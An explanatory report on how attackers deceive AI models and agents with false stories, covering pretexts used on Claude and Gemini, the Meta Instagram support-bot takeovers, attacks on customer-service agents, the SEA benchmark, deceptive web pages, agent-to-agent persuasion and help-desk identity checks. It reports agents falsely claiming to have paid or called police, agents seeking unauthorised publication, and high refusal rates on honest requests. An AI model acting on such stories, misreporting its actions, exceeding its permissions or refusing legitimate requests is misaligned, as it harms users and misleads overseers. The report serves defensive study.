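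A human consultant would normally want written permission from an organisation before attacking its systems as a test, but Claude had only the operators' word. The company discovered the campaign because of the sustained activity, and nothing in the account suggests that Claude ever recognised that the story was false.

Attackers have kept using this kind of pretext. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group that invented a security audit to get Gemini's help finding flaws in the software of routers and other devices.

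Even a true statement about the requester may reveal little about their purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage campaign against roughly fifty organisations. Anthropic identified two of its operators as undergraduates at a Chinese university's school of computer and communication engineering, so they could have truthfully introduced themselves as students. In another case, an attacker claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies, after breaking into and extorting the same companies. An assistant that had checked these people's credentials might have trusted them more.

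Similar doubts arise in biology. The radio station WDBO reports another case from Anthropic's 2026 account, in which a user wanted help with a grant proposal for research that would alter the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic said such work could lead to better vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous. The proposal might be genuine, but the model would still have to account for what someone could do with the results.

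### What developers tell their models to assume

Developers have to decide in advance how much such stories should count. OpenAI started with a generous rule in its Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists the first version's defaults, which included assuming the best intentions from users and developers and asking clarifying questions when necessary.

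OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguishes fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override. A user's story may reasonably change how a model applies a default, such as how much medical detail it gives someone who claims to be a nurse, but it should not persuade the model to do something a fixed rule forbids. An attacker therefore has reason to make a request look as if only defaults apply to it.

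In August 2026 the company revised the document again to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). In October it restructured the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend.

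This guidance is most useful for honest people who explain themselves badly. A model with access to a user's earlier questions about a chemistry course can interpret the next one correctly. But a dishonest user can also supply that context by asking coursework questions for several weeks. The resulting record seems to confirm the user's story, although all of it comes from the user.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the October version similar to its predecessor in practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A request with two equally plausible purposes is one such case.

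Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to choose the best response for everyone who might send the same message. If the message states the sender's occupation, Claude has to consider everyone who might make that claim with the same question, including people who add it because they have heard it works.

The more reliably a claim gets results, the less it should count as evidence of honesty, because attackers learn to make it. Suppose 990 honest people and 10 attackers ask the same security question, and 330 of the honest people mention a competition. If no attacker mentions one, the claim is strong evidence of honesty. But if all ten attackers have learned to mention one, they make up about 3% of the people who do, compared with 1% of everyone who asks. The claim is then weak evidence of an attack, even though about 97% of the people who make it are telling the truth.

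Developers also try to make the judgement matter less. OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards a model for giving whatever help is safe regardless of the requester's purpose. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, Anthropic instead passes security questions that it detects in queries to its Fable model to a less capable model, and keeps Fable queries for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. Liars therefore get weaker help and leave a record, but so do honest security professionals unless the developer has vetted them for fuller access.

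### Whether to give the benefit of the doubt

The main argument for believing people is that most of them are honest and need the help. Over-refusal is easy to overlook because the people refused mostly go elsewhere. A nurse who cannot get an answer about a dangerous dose may have to rely on a worse source, and a small company without security staff may leave a flaw unfixed. Anthropic makes a similar argument about Claude, saying that the abilities attackers exploited are also crucial for defence and that its own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the espionage campaign. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells Claude, but defenders and attackers do need much of the same knowledge.

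Demanding a better story can also favour liars over honest users. Someone who writes in a second language, or who does not realise that their profession is worth mentioning, may explain an honest request badly, while a practised liar will mention a suitable profession and project in the right tone. A model that rewards convincing explanations is therefore testing people's skill at explaining themselves, which honest people have had less reason to practise.

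However, when a model wrongly trusts a requester, the requester benefits and other people usually bear the harm. The roughly 30 organisations in the espionage campaign had no chance to dispute the claim that someone was testing their defences on their behalf. Unlike a person, who takes a risk with one stranger at a time, a model that tends to accept a story tends to accept it from everyone who tells it. Telling the story also takes almost no effort. In Google's account, the attackers only had to mention a competition to get past a refusal.

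These arguments are stronger for some requests than for others. A model can take a student's word when the answer is in any textbook, because a lie would do little harm. It should not attack a company's network on someone's word alone, however plausible the person sounds. In both cases, a useful test is whether the model's help would still be acceptable if the story were false. This test restates the earlier rule of weighing the probability of dishonesty against the possible loss, but a model can often apply it without estimating how honest the person is.

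The question does not settle requests in which honest people need the same details that would make the answer dangerous, as in much security research. A professional repairing a particular flaw needs a detailed answer, which would also help an attacker exploit it. Giving everyone the benefit of the doubt would help some attackers, while refusing everyone would leave some flaws unrepaired. For these requests too, developers need evidence from outside the conversation.

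### Models and people as targets

An attacker can keep repeating a request to a model because a new conversation often has no record of the last one. A worker who refuses a caller may recognise the voice an hour later. At the average rates in the study by Meincke and colleagues, a single persuasive request succeeds 51% of the time, while a plain request tried in up to five separate conversations would succeed at least once about 89% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because the average combines requests that models often granted with others that they nearly always refused. Still, the comparison suggests that repeating a request can work better than persuasion, and that making a model harder to persuade does not address repetition, which is the easier method.

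A company can limit attempts per account even if the model has no memory of them, but this does little to stop attackers who can spread their attempts across many accounts. Google's 2026 report describes automated pipelines for registering new accounts. Anthropic found attackers using access keys stolen from its customers, which made the activity appear to come from the keys' owners.

Forgetting also helps the defender. The university employees whom Bullée and colleagues warned about telephone fraud seemed to lose the benefit within two weeks, but a company can repeat its warning to a model at the start of every conversation. Unless the product stores memories, a requester also can't build up sympathy over several conversations, as they might with a worker over several calls. They can still build up to a request within one conversation, as the result for commitment shows. A company could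 reduce this risk by having a fresh copy of the model review any sensitive decision, with access only to the request and the evidence for it.

An attacker can also practise, because a developer supplies the same model to many companies. They can open their own account, try different stories until one works, and then use it on a business whose AI agent runs on the same model. The business doesn't see the failed attempts, whereas practising on a human help desk means making real calls that staff might report. Each business gives its agent its own instructions and tools, so a story that worked in practice sessions may still fail, but the attacker can rule out the stories that the model is most likely to refuse.

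Because copies of a model are identical, a developer can correct all of them at once, which is not possible with human help-desk workers. Google says it strengthened Gemini and its classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for misuse, after both of the pretexts in its 2025 account. The value of such a correction depends on how well it covers the next version of the story. Uppaal and colleagues found that a change of wording alone often determined whether a model answered an ambiguous request safely, so correcting only the wording that attackers used last time may achieve little.

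Models should have a clear advantage over people in refusing requests. There is no good reason to think that a model finds refusal awkward, and it can ask for the same proof as politely in its thousandth conversation of the day as in its first. But a model can still give in as an embarrassed person would, without feeling embarrassed. In the persuasion study, compliance nearly doubled when the imaginary requester was a relative instead of a stranger, although the model had no family relationship to protect. Developers therefore have to train for this advantage and test for it.

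Lying to a model also takes less nerve than lying to a person. A caller who stumbles may make the worker suspicious, but someone typing to a model can take an hour over each sentence or have software write it. In the espionage campaign, the attackers' software sent Claude thousands of requests at peak, at several operations per second, faster than any team of callers could have contacted a help desk.

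All this activity leaves a written record if the model runs on the developer's computers. Anthropic used such records to map the espionage campaign over ten days, ban the accounts and notify affected organisations. A help desk can record its calls too, but text is easier to search for a story that many requesters have told. These records mainly help after an attack, however, and did not keep the attackers out of the organisations they had already entered. Likewise, if an AI agent resets a password or sends a payment because of a false story, the loss may be impossible to reverse even with a complete record.

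## AI agents that control accounts and money

A false story can lead an AI agent that controls accounts to do harm directly, by resetting a password or sending a payment. A model that only answers questions may give a bad answer, but someone still has to use that answer to do harm.

In an AI agent, a model reads the request and chooses a tool, such as one for sending password reset links, and ordinary software then carries out the action or blocks it. If the software sends reset links only to the email address on file, a liar gains nothing by persuading the model to try sending one elsewhere. When a fraud succeeds, the model may have acted on a false claim, the software may have lacked a necessary check, or both. The fix depends on which failed, because training a model to be more careful does not add a missing check to the code.

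### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026 Meta announced an AI support assistant for all Facebook and Instagram accounts. It could reset passwords and perform other critical account maintenance, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Customers had reason to want one, because recovering a valuable Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026).

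From April 17, attackers used the assistant to take over other people's accounts. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) describes how they told the assistant they were locked out and had it send what they needed to reset the password to an email address unconnected to the account. In a video that circulated on Telegram, the attacker also appeared to be connecting from near the account holder's home. Neither the email address nor the apparent location could verify the requester's identity, because the requester controlled both.

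The pretext was thin. Honest users of the tool were locked out too, and a customer who had lost an old mailbox might well have asked for a reset at a new address. No one could therefore have told from the wording of the request whether the account's owner was asking.

The attackers briefly defaced several well-known accounts with pro-Iranian images. These included the dormant Obama White House account and that of John Bentivegna, the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. They also took over the cosmetics retailer Sephora's account. According to Krebs on Security, the attackers claimed to have seized short account names with a resale value of more than $500,000.

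Meta says it discovered the flaw on May 31, the same weekend that instructions spread widely on Telegram. By then, the attacks had gone on for more than six weeks. They may have started even earlier. *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that 404 Media had seen Telegram messages suggesting the method was several months old.

Meta reported 20,225 affected people, 30 of them in Maine, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general about 37 users there, explains that the company counted people whose password someone had reset through the tool, who did not use two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered. The true number may be smaller, because some of those supposed intruders may have been the rightful owners using the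 tool as intended. Meta's difficulty in telling them apart afterwards shows how similar the honest and dishonest requests were.

Two-factor authentication protected the accounts that had it. In the other accounts, intruders could have read direct messages, contact details and dates of birth. Meta said it did not know what, if anything, they had looked at.

Meta disabled the tool on the day of the discovery, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made affected users prove their identity again. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that takeovers continued after Meta announced a fix. People who had lost their accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human about the problem.

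### A software bug or a gullible chatbot

Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It said a bug in separate code kept the system from comparing the address the requester gave with the one on the account. The system should have rejected any address that did not match, but it sent the link anyway.

Others described attackers talking an AI into helping them. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to persuasion and trickery. In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that Meta had probably blocked this tactic, but that many others exist and "cannot be blocked as a class". He concluded that such chatbots are not trustworthy enough for account recovery.

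Meta has an interest in blaming a bug, since a bug is easier to fix than a chatbot that is easily deceived. But the public evidence shows very little persuasion. The attackers made requests, and the system carried them out. To show that the model was at fault, one would need to know whether Meta had assigned it to judge requesters and whether it ever refused any, and Meta has not disclosed either.

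Both descriptions can be true, since the model passed on a stranger's address without objecting and the software that should have caught the mismatch did not. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, blamed the whole arrangement, writing that Meta had connected its support system to a chatbot that could "fast-forward through the entire account recovery process" (Willison, 2026). On this view, the chatbot was in the same position as the help-desk agents in the Clorox case, who could reset passwords without completing a check.

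Schneier is right that nobody can list every false story in advance, but a company can block an action without recognising the story behind it. Software that compares two addresses treats a locked-out customer, a grieving relative and a thief alike, so it also turns away the customer who really has lost the old mailbox. Meta would have to offer that customer another route, and attackers would try that route next. Schneier's objection applies fully to that route if a chatbot decides who may use it.

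### Similar flaws in other support agents

Other companies have had problems similar to Instagram's. Inti De Ceukelaire, a security researcher, spent a few weekends testing customer-service agents and presented the results at DEF CON 34, a 2026 hacker conference. The work earned more than $50,000 in bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws.

*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026), a write-up of a talk, describes agents that treated a message's apparent sender as proof of identity. The agent looked up that customer's account and could then act on it, or send private details to somewhere the attacker could read them. Some companies authenticated incoming messages, but the authentication software and the agent followed different rules and could identify different senders for the same message, which the attacker exploited.

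Limits on repeated attempts also had gaps. An agent might stop a requester who guessed too many security codes in a chat, while the same company's automated telephone line let the requester start again. De Ceukelaire took over one account by telephone because the answer to the security question was four digits and the line allowed enough guesses to find them.

Some companies require a person to approve what the agent proposes, but Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found that attackers could mislead the approver too. In one type of attack, the approver saw a harmless message while the agent read different text. In another, the attacker made it look as if the company had already approved a refund. An approver who sees only what the requester supplied has no more evidence than the agent.

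The bounties indicate that companies took at least some of these findings seriously. The write-up does not report how many agents resisted the same methods, so it shows that the flaws exist but not how common they are. It appears on the site of Intigriti, a bug bounty company that De Ceukelaire helped found.

A related problem is that an agent inside a company can become what security researchers call a confused deputy, an intermediary that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack*, a poster at the same conference, reports a month of authorised attacks on two assistants that employees used through the workplace chat service Slack. The assistants carried out requests with the broad permissions of their own accounts instead of those of the person asking. An employee who is not allowed to open a file might get its contents from such an assistant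 by asking for them, without lying.

Better judgement in the model would not remove most of these flaws, because the model was given the wrong identity or too much power from the start. A test of how well models judge a liar needs surrounding software that works and must leave the decision to the model.

### The SEA benchmark

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests an AI agent that manages a simulated person's messages, accounts and payments. An attacker contacts the agent while posing as someone that person trusts. The attacker can only send messages and cannot change the agent's instructions or tamper with its tools, so the agent itself must choose to take any harmful action.

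The team designed the benchmark's 320 tasks by hand in consultation with anti-fraud specialists. Half are in Chinese and half in English, and they cover eight areas, including payments, shopping, travel and work, using more than 30 simulated apps. In a typical task, the attacker poses as a parent with a medical emergency and asks for a trivial sum, then for larger ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 played the attacker throughout and gave up after five refusals in a row.

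An attack succeeded if the agent made an unauthorised payment or gave away sensitive information. He and colleagues could read this directly from the records of what the agent did. They also measured how many of the available opportunities to check a claim the agent took, and used another model to count how often it claimed to have done something it had not. The results for the 11 models without extra safety instructions were:

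| Model | Successful attacks, Chinese | Successful attacks, English | Possible checks made, Chinese | False claims of action, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | not tested | 13.8% | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 9.5% | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 40.6% | 17.9% | 195 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2% | 50.0% | 14.2% | 212 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 38.8% | 11.5% | 287 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 58.1% | 39.4% | 15.1% | 216 |
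| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 53.7% | 15.3% | 187 |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 31.6% | 246 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.6% | 75.0% | 6.7% | 191 |
| Seed-2.0 | 79.4% | 94.4% | 13.8% | 227 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 90.0% | 9.9% | 120 |

GPT-6 led GPT-5.4 in Chinese by only two of 160 tasks, which means little. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Losses differed even more. GPT-5.4 lost an average of ¥53 of the user's money per task, while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, lost ¥3,536. The worst conversation cost more than ¥40,000.

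He and colleagues conclude from the shifts in results between Chinese and English that resistance to social engineering depends on language. But they wrote the two sets of tasks separately, with different characters, apps and social expectations, so another possible explanation is that some English tasks are harder for a given model than their Chinese counterparts. Translating the same tasks would test the effect of language more directly.

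Agents often failed by judging each request in isolation. An agent would pay a small fee, then larger and larger ones, without adding up what the supposed relative had already received. This resembles the persuasion experiment in which an easier first request increased compliance the most. In other cases, the attacker led the agent to a fake web page, where it entered the real password from the user's password manager. A person would have had to remember or look up the password, which would have given them time to become suspicious.

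When He and colleagues had models write the attack plans instead of people, the best of these plans succeeded against Qwen3-8B 31.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the human-written plans. The models tended to ask for implausible sums too early and to mention things that did not fit the user's life. A company that tests its agent only with attacks written by a model, with no more guidance than these models had, could overestimate how well the agent resists manipulation.

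### Agents that claim to have acted

In some of the false claims in the table, agents reported calling the police without using any tool. In others, agents told the attacker they had sent money when they had not. These false payment claims make the success rates harder to interpret, because an agent that only claims to have paid counts as having resisted the attack.

He and colleagues argue that much of Claude Opus 4.6's apparent safety came from claiming actions it had not taken. They may be right, but they do not report how many of its 195 claims were about payments and how many were about protective steps. A false report of calling the police does not by itself stop a transfer. It also does harm by leading the user to believe that someone has dealt with the fraud.

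On 40 honest Chinese requests, no model made more than five false claims, and Claude Opus 4.6 made three. These results count against the researchers' suggestion that an agent that makes many false claims under attack would be equally unreliable in ordinary work. Something about the attacks, perhaps the length of the conversations or the pressure to respond, seems to prompt the false claims. The counts are approximate, although the model that did the counting agreed fairly well with human annotators on a sample of 100 conversations.

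### What checking achieved

In Chinese, agents made on average only about 14.5% of the checks available to them, even though every agent had instructions in its standard prompt to verify suspicious requests through independent channels before acting.

Agents that checked more were not reliably safer. A check protects the user only if the agent refuses to pay when the check fails. DeepSeek-v4 made 31.6% of the possible checks, about twice as many as any other model in the table, but attackers still succeeded in 75% of its tasks. GPT-5.4 lost far less despite making far fewer checks, apparently because it was reluctant to pay at all.

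The benchmark's four levels of difficulty help to explain when checks fail. At the two lower levels, the attacker knows little about the user, and the agent can call relatives who truthfully deny the attacker's story. At the third level, the attacker knows details such as medical information and past payments, and the agent can't reach the relatives. At the fourth, accomplices answer in the relatives' place and confirm the story.

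Attack success rose sharply at the third level. He and colleagues take this as confirmation that open checking channels are the main defence. But the attackers also knew more at that level, which could have made them more convincing even if the channels had stayed open. Their plans were also longer, with five to eight steps instead of one to three, and an attack counted as successful if any step worked. As a hypothetical example, if each step independently worked 20% of the time, a two-step plan would succeed 36% of the time and a six-step plan 74%. The design cannot separate these three possible causes. A test that closed the channels but kept the attacker's knowledge and plan the same would separate the effect of the channels from the other two.

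Under the standard prompt, an agent that could not verify a suspicious request, for example because a relative was unreachable, should have withheld the money. Many of the failures at the third level are therefore better described as payments made without verification than as cases where verification became impossible. Even on the easiest level, where one call would have exposed the lie, attackers succeeded against Qwen3-8B 72.5% of the time.

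Checking a request with others can fail when the attacker has accomplices. In one published conversation, DeepSeek-v4 contacted all five people or services it could have checked with, received false confirmation, and sent $6,550 in six payments. Its checking was perfect by the benchmark's measure, but the attacker controlled the answers, so the agent gained no independent evidence. A limit on payments would have protected the agent better than another person to contact.

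### The cost to honest requesters

An agent can avoid every fraud by refusing every payment. He and colleagues therefore also gave each model except GPT-6 40 honest requests in each language, from real contacts whose identity the agent could confirm. They also measured how two ways of making agents safer against the attacks affected these honest requests. For GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, they added a safety prompt with five rules, such as verifying a requester's identity before any transfer. For Qwen3-8B, they used further training. The results in Chinese were:

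| Agent | Successful attacks | Honest requests completed | Completed after a check | Honest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety prompt | 0.6% | 27.5% | 27.5% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 100% | 10.0% | 0% |
| GLM-5 with safety prompt | 36.9% | 90.0% | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 38.8% | 87.5% | 77.5% | 5.0% |

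The safety prompt cut successful attacks on GPT-5.4 to one in 160. The resulting assistant refused more than half of the honest requests, which few people would want, but GPT-5.4 had already refused 45% without the prompt. The prompt added four refusals out of 40 requests and left the number completed unchanged, though the agent now checked each of those before completing it. In English, the prompt cut successful attacks from 43.1% to 16.3% without increasing refusals, but the agent completed fewer honest requests.

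GLM-5 with the safety prompt shows that an agent can check most honest requests and still complete them. During attacks, it checked about as often as DeepSeek-v4 (31.8% compared with 31.6%), and attackers succeeded half as often. But more than a third of attacks still succeeded, and its false claims of action rose from 187 to 221.

Whether GLM-5's prompt is worth using depends on how common fraud is. It prevented about 25 successful attacks per 100 attempts, but it also stopped the agent from completing 10 of every 100 honest requests. If one request in 1,000 is fraudulent, the prompt is worth using only if a successful fraud costs about 400 times as much as the benefit of completing an honest request. If one in 100 is fraudulent, the ratio falls to about 40. The loss from a fraudulent transfer of savings easily exceeds either ratio, though the loss from a shared restaurant bill may not.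 An agent might therefore need strict rules for large payments and looser rules for small ones, as long as it adds up small payments to the same person.

The training method, META-SEA, produced the largest improvement. GPT-5.4 designed attacks and revised them after seeing how Qwen3-8B responded. The method rewarded Qwen3-8B for each check and each refusal to give in to pressure, and penalized it for each dangerous action, both during the conversation and at the end. The training also included honest requests, which discouraged the model from refusing everything. When the researchers gave rewards only at the end, on a smaller set of 40 tasks, the model learned to refuse but made 14.2% of the possible checks instead of 25.2%.

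The benchmark's honest requests were easier to recognise than many real ones because they came in a normal tone, while the attackers used urgency and emotion. A real parent calling from a hospital would sound much more like the attackers, and the benchmark does not measure how often an agent would turn that parent away. Agents could therefore over-refuse more often in emergencies than the benchmark shows, and refusal does the most harm in those cases.

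SEA mostly tests impersonation and pressure, with attackers who claim to be relatives or colleagues, invent emergencies and escalate their demands. None of the results isolates feigned confusion, so an attacker who pretended not to understand how to receive a payment might do better or worse. The simulated apps also lack protections such as delayed payments, which could stop some frauds after the agent had made its mistake.

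He and colleagues also ran the Chinese tasks with prompt injection added to the false story. Successful attacks on GPT-5.4 rose from 18.1% to 68.8%. Its safety prompt no longer gave much protection, and 45.0% of attacks succeeded even with it. Successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 35.0% to 15.6%, perhaps because the injected instructions made the attack easier to detect. Developers therefore cannot assume that an agent that resists one method also resists the other.

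### Deception by web pages

An agent that browses the web can encounter a false story on a page, without anyone messaging it. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Bots Take the Bait*, tested five open-source systems that let a model operate a browser. They built 500 tasks, including shopping and filling in surveys, and placed a deceptive element on each page, such as a request for a bank card number at the end of a customer survey. On average, the agents took the action the deception was meant to cause in 67.5% of tasks.

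Pages that presented the harmful step as part of the user's own task succeeded 76.0% of the time, and those that imitated a trusted organisation succeeded 75.8% of the time. Urgency was the least effective, at 62.6%. In a smaller experiment on course registration, agents completed the harmful extra step 55% of the time when the page gave no reason for it, and 78.4% of the time when the page said the step was necessary for registering. Much of the danger came from the agents' tendency to complete forms, and the false reason increased it.

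The models' safety training protected sensitive data better than it prevented unnecessary permissions. Agents gave away highly sensitive data, such as card and identity numbers, in 56.4% of the tasks that sought it, but granted unnecessary permissions in 80.9% of the tasks that sought them. Many websites ordinarily ask for permission to use a camera, so that request is more ambiguous than a demand for an identity number during a product search.

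These rates come from GPT-4o, an older model, and current models may do better. Wu and colleagues also built a separate program that compared each page and each proposed action with the user's request, and stopped the agent when they conflicted. It cut attack success by up to 78.1% on average and added 7.7% to the running time. An agent's user has usually stated the task in advance, so the program can check against a record that doesn't come from the web page. A help desk that answers strangers has no such record of what the account holder wants.

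### Deception by other agents

Agents increasingly take requests from other agents, and a genuine partner can ask for more than anyone has authorised. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) describes an agent that had permission to prepare a document but not to publish it. After it agreed to help another agent prepare the document, the other agent proposed publishing it and, in half of the cases, also argued that the earlier agreement supported publication.

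With that argument, the agent requested unauthorised publication in 58 of 60 cases, up from 26 of 60 without it. Nothing else differed between the two conditions, and the agent had its facts right in both. Like the salesperson who stretches a manager's vague permission, the deceiver relied on a real agreement and misrepresented only what it covered. Checking the other agent's identity would not have helped, because it was genuine.

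Boots also tried showing the agent where each report had come from, and unauthorised requests under attack rose from 47.5% to 76.25%. The experiment does not explain the increase, but a report's origin has no bearing on whether the user has approved publication. When the agent instead received validated evidence and instructions to check the scope of its permission, the rate was 15%. The study used one small model, Qwen3-4B, and two fictional tasks, so the percentages may not apply to larger models.

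In these experiments, no request to publish led to an unauthorised publication. A gateway that Boots had placed between the agent and the publishing tool compared every request with the user's actual permission. The gateway did not read the conversation, so the other agent's argument could not affect it.

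## Checking who is asking

The gateway in Boots's experiment could compare a request with the user's permission because it already had the user's identity and a record of what they had allowed. An assistant who answers strangers has only their claims to be a certain person (identity), to be entitled to what they want (authority), and to want it for an acceptable reason (purpose).

Suppose a woman calls a hospital's records office and asks for a former patient's file. She says she is a doctor at another hospital, is treating the patient, and needs the file to plan the treatment. The office can check the first two claims against evidence that other people created before the call. Her employer's switchboard or staff list can confirm that she works there, and a referral would show whether she is treating the patient. The office can't check her purpose this way because it concerns what she will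 do with the file afterwards, and even a doctor who is treating the patient could sell the file to a newspaper.

Identity and authority also need separate checks. Anderson's *Security Engineering* describes a telephone hoaxer who called himself Officer Scott. Between 1995 and 2005, he ordered the managers of more than 68 American shops and restaurants to detain and strip-search a young employee on suspicion of theft. Calling the police station would have exposed him, but the managers had reason to refuse even without calling, because a real officer has no authority to order a manager to strip-search anyone. At least 13 people who obeyed faced criminal charges, and courts convicted seven.

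An organisation can sometimes check whether a requester has permission instead of trying to judge their purpose. If a company wants to attack another company's systems to test their defences, the owner of those systems can confirm whether it agreed to the test. The owner's consent doesn't show that the testers have good motives, but it makes their motives matter less, because the owner has accepted the risk.

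### False calls to an English health authority

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, produced one of the few counts of how often people try to get records under a pretext. Nearly everyone in Britain is registered with the National Health Service, so private detectives who wanted to trace someone would call a health office and pose as a colleague. In 1996 Anderson and others trained the staff of one English health authority to identify and report such calls. The staff found about 30 a week. Anderson calculated that if other areas were similar, Britain had about 6,000 such calls a week.

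The national figure is one authority's calls multiplied by 200, so it could be far off. The local count covers only calls that made the staff suspicious, so it leaves out the most convincing impostors and may include some honest callers. Even so, 30 calls a week at a single office shows they were routine.

Anderson hoped the Department of Health would introduce safeguards nationwide, but by his account the department was furious at the intrusion and ordered the authority to stop cooperating. Years later, auditors called 45 doctors' surgeries and asked for personal information about 51 patients. Staff asked for proof of identity in one case and gave out the information in the other 50. American tax officials did somewhat better in 2007, when inspectors called 102 of them, asked for their user IDs and told them to change their password to one the caller chose. Sixty-two complied, although their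 agency had been through similar tests in 2001 and 2004.

The surgeries did not check who was calling at all. A single refusal cannot show how well asking for proof would work against a better-prepared caller. According to Anderson, privacy law did little to solve the British problem, which subsided after more than a decade because administrators stopped answering the phone.

### What five common checks prove

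Help desks that do check callers mostly use some combination of five methods:

| Check | What it proves | How it fails | Counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The requester knows certain facts | Others can find, buy or guess the answers | Software compares the answers and reports only pass or fail |
| Calling back on a number on file | Whoever answers that phone confirms the request | An attacker has changed or taken over the number | Software sends a code or question to the contact on file |
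| A manager's approval | Someone with authority agrees | The manager is careless, or is also an impostor | Software holds the action until a named person approves it |
| Video or in-person identification | The requester matches the photo on a document | Forged documents and faked video | A separate identity service examines the person and reports the result |
| A registered device | The requester controls a device enrolled earlier | Theft, or a help desk that enrols the attacker's device | The requester signs in with the device before the agent can open the account |

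Knowledge questions are the weakest of these. NIST withdrew them as a way of signing in because, as *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers* explains, the answers are often "private but not secret". People also give the same answers to several companies, so a thief who steals them from one can use them at another. NIST's current *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which apply to US government services online, forbid using knowledge questions to verify identity. They also reject as evidence knowledge of a Social Security number, which Hewlett-Packard's investigators had relied on.

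NIST still allows such questions as part of a wider fraud-detection programme, where a wrong answer might be worth recording even though a right one proves little. It also requires organisations to stop rejected applicants from working out which of their details were correct. A worker who tells a caller that only the postcode is wrong has confirmed everything else. An AI agent that can see the right answers might make the same mistake, or might accept a nearly right answer on the grounds that an honest customer could have misremembered. Having software compare the answers instead avoids both problems, but it does not make the facts any more secret.

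An out-of-band check verifies a request over a separate channel from the one that carried it. The best-known example is calling back. The worker hangs up, finds the number in the company's own records and asks whoever answers whether they made the request. A number the caller supplies is useless for this. The number on file can be useless too if an attacker has already had it changed, as Clorox says happened to the phone that received one employee's login codes. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* therefore treats changing a number like adding a new way to log in, so the person must first prove who they are. It also advises organisations to consider signs that someone has recently moved the number to another SIM card.

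Where a human worker would call back, an AI agent usually relies on a code that software sends to the account holder's phone. An attacker can call the account holder, pose as the company and ask for the code, a weakness that a spoken call-back does not have. A worker who calls back can ask whether the person really wants their wages paid into a different account. An automated message can do much the same if it states what the code will authorise as well as the code.

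A manager's approval is mainly evidence of authority. The manager can confirm that an employee may open a folder, but doesn't know whether the caller is that employee. The worker handling the request also has to hear from the manager directly. Anderson describes callers who pose as the chief executive's assistant and make trivial requests until the staff accept the story, then ask for a new password for the boss.

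People can also approve a request without reading it. Attackers have sent account holders so many login prompts that some people approved one to make them stop, so NIST no longer accepts prompts that only ask the account holder to compare two codes and approve. The account holder must now copy a code from one device to the other. An operator could similarly require anyone who approves an AI agent's actions to enter key details, such as the amount and recipient of a payment. The approver must get these details from the software that will make the payment, because Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found that attackers could alter what an approver saw.

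Video and in-person checks match a face to a document, but the worker must still match the document to the account, because a genuine passport in a common name may belong to a different customer. A copy of a document proves even less. Anderson notes that bogus landlords often send copies of their ID to prospective tenants, which genuine landlords never do. A familiar voice is not good evidence either. NIST bans voice comparison for logging in and added protections against deepfakes to its latest rules.

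Automated face and fingerprint checks have much more trouble stopping deliberate fakes than avoiding ordinary mistakes, and NIST's targets reflect this. A system should mistake one person for another in no more than 1 in 10,000 comparisons, but it can accept almost 7% of fakes and still meet the target for them. NIST allows these checks at login only together with a physical device. An AI agent looking at a selfie uploaded to a chat has neither the device nor a system built to detect fakes, so its operator should leave the comparison to a specialised service.

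A registered device is the strongest of the five for everyday use. A caller can't talk their way into having one, and some devices hold a secret key that never leaves them. Attackers therefore prefer to have the help desk enrol a new device, as Scattered Spider's callers did. If the account holder willingly cooperates with the attacker, NIST says that "virtually nothing can be done" through authentication.

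### Customers who have lost their proof

Honest people often contact a help desk because they have lost the phone or device that would identify them. Under NIST's account recovery rules, someone whose account normally requires two proofs of identity can supply two recovery codes from different sources, supply one code and use a login method that still works, or repeat the original identity check. The codes can come from a printout the person has kept, a message to an address on file, or a trusted friend or relative the person named in advance.

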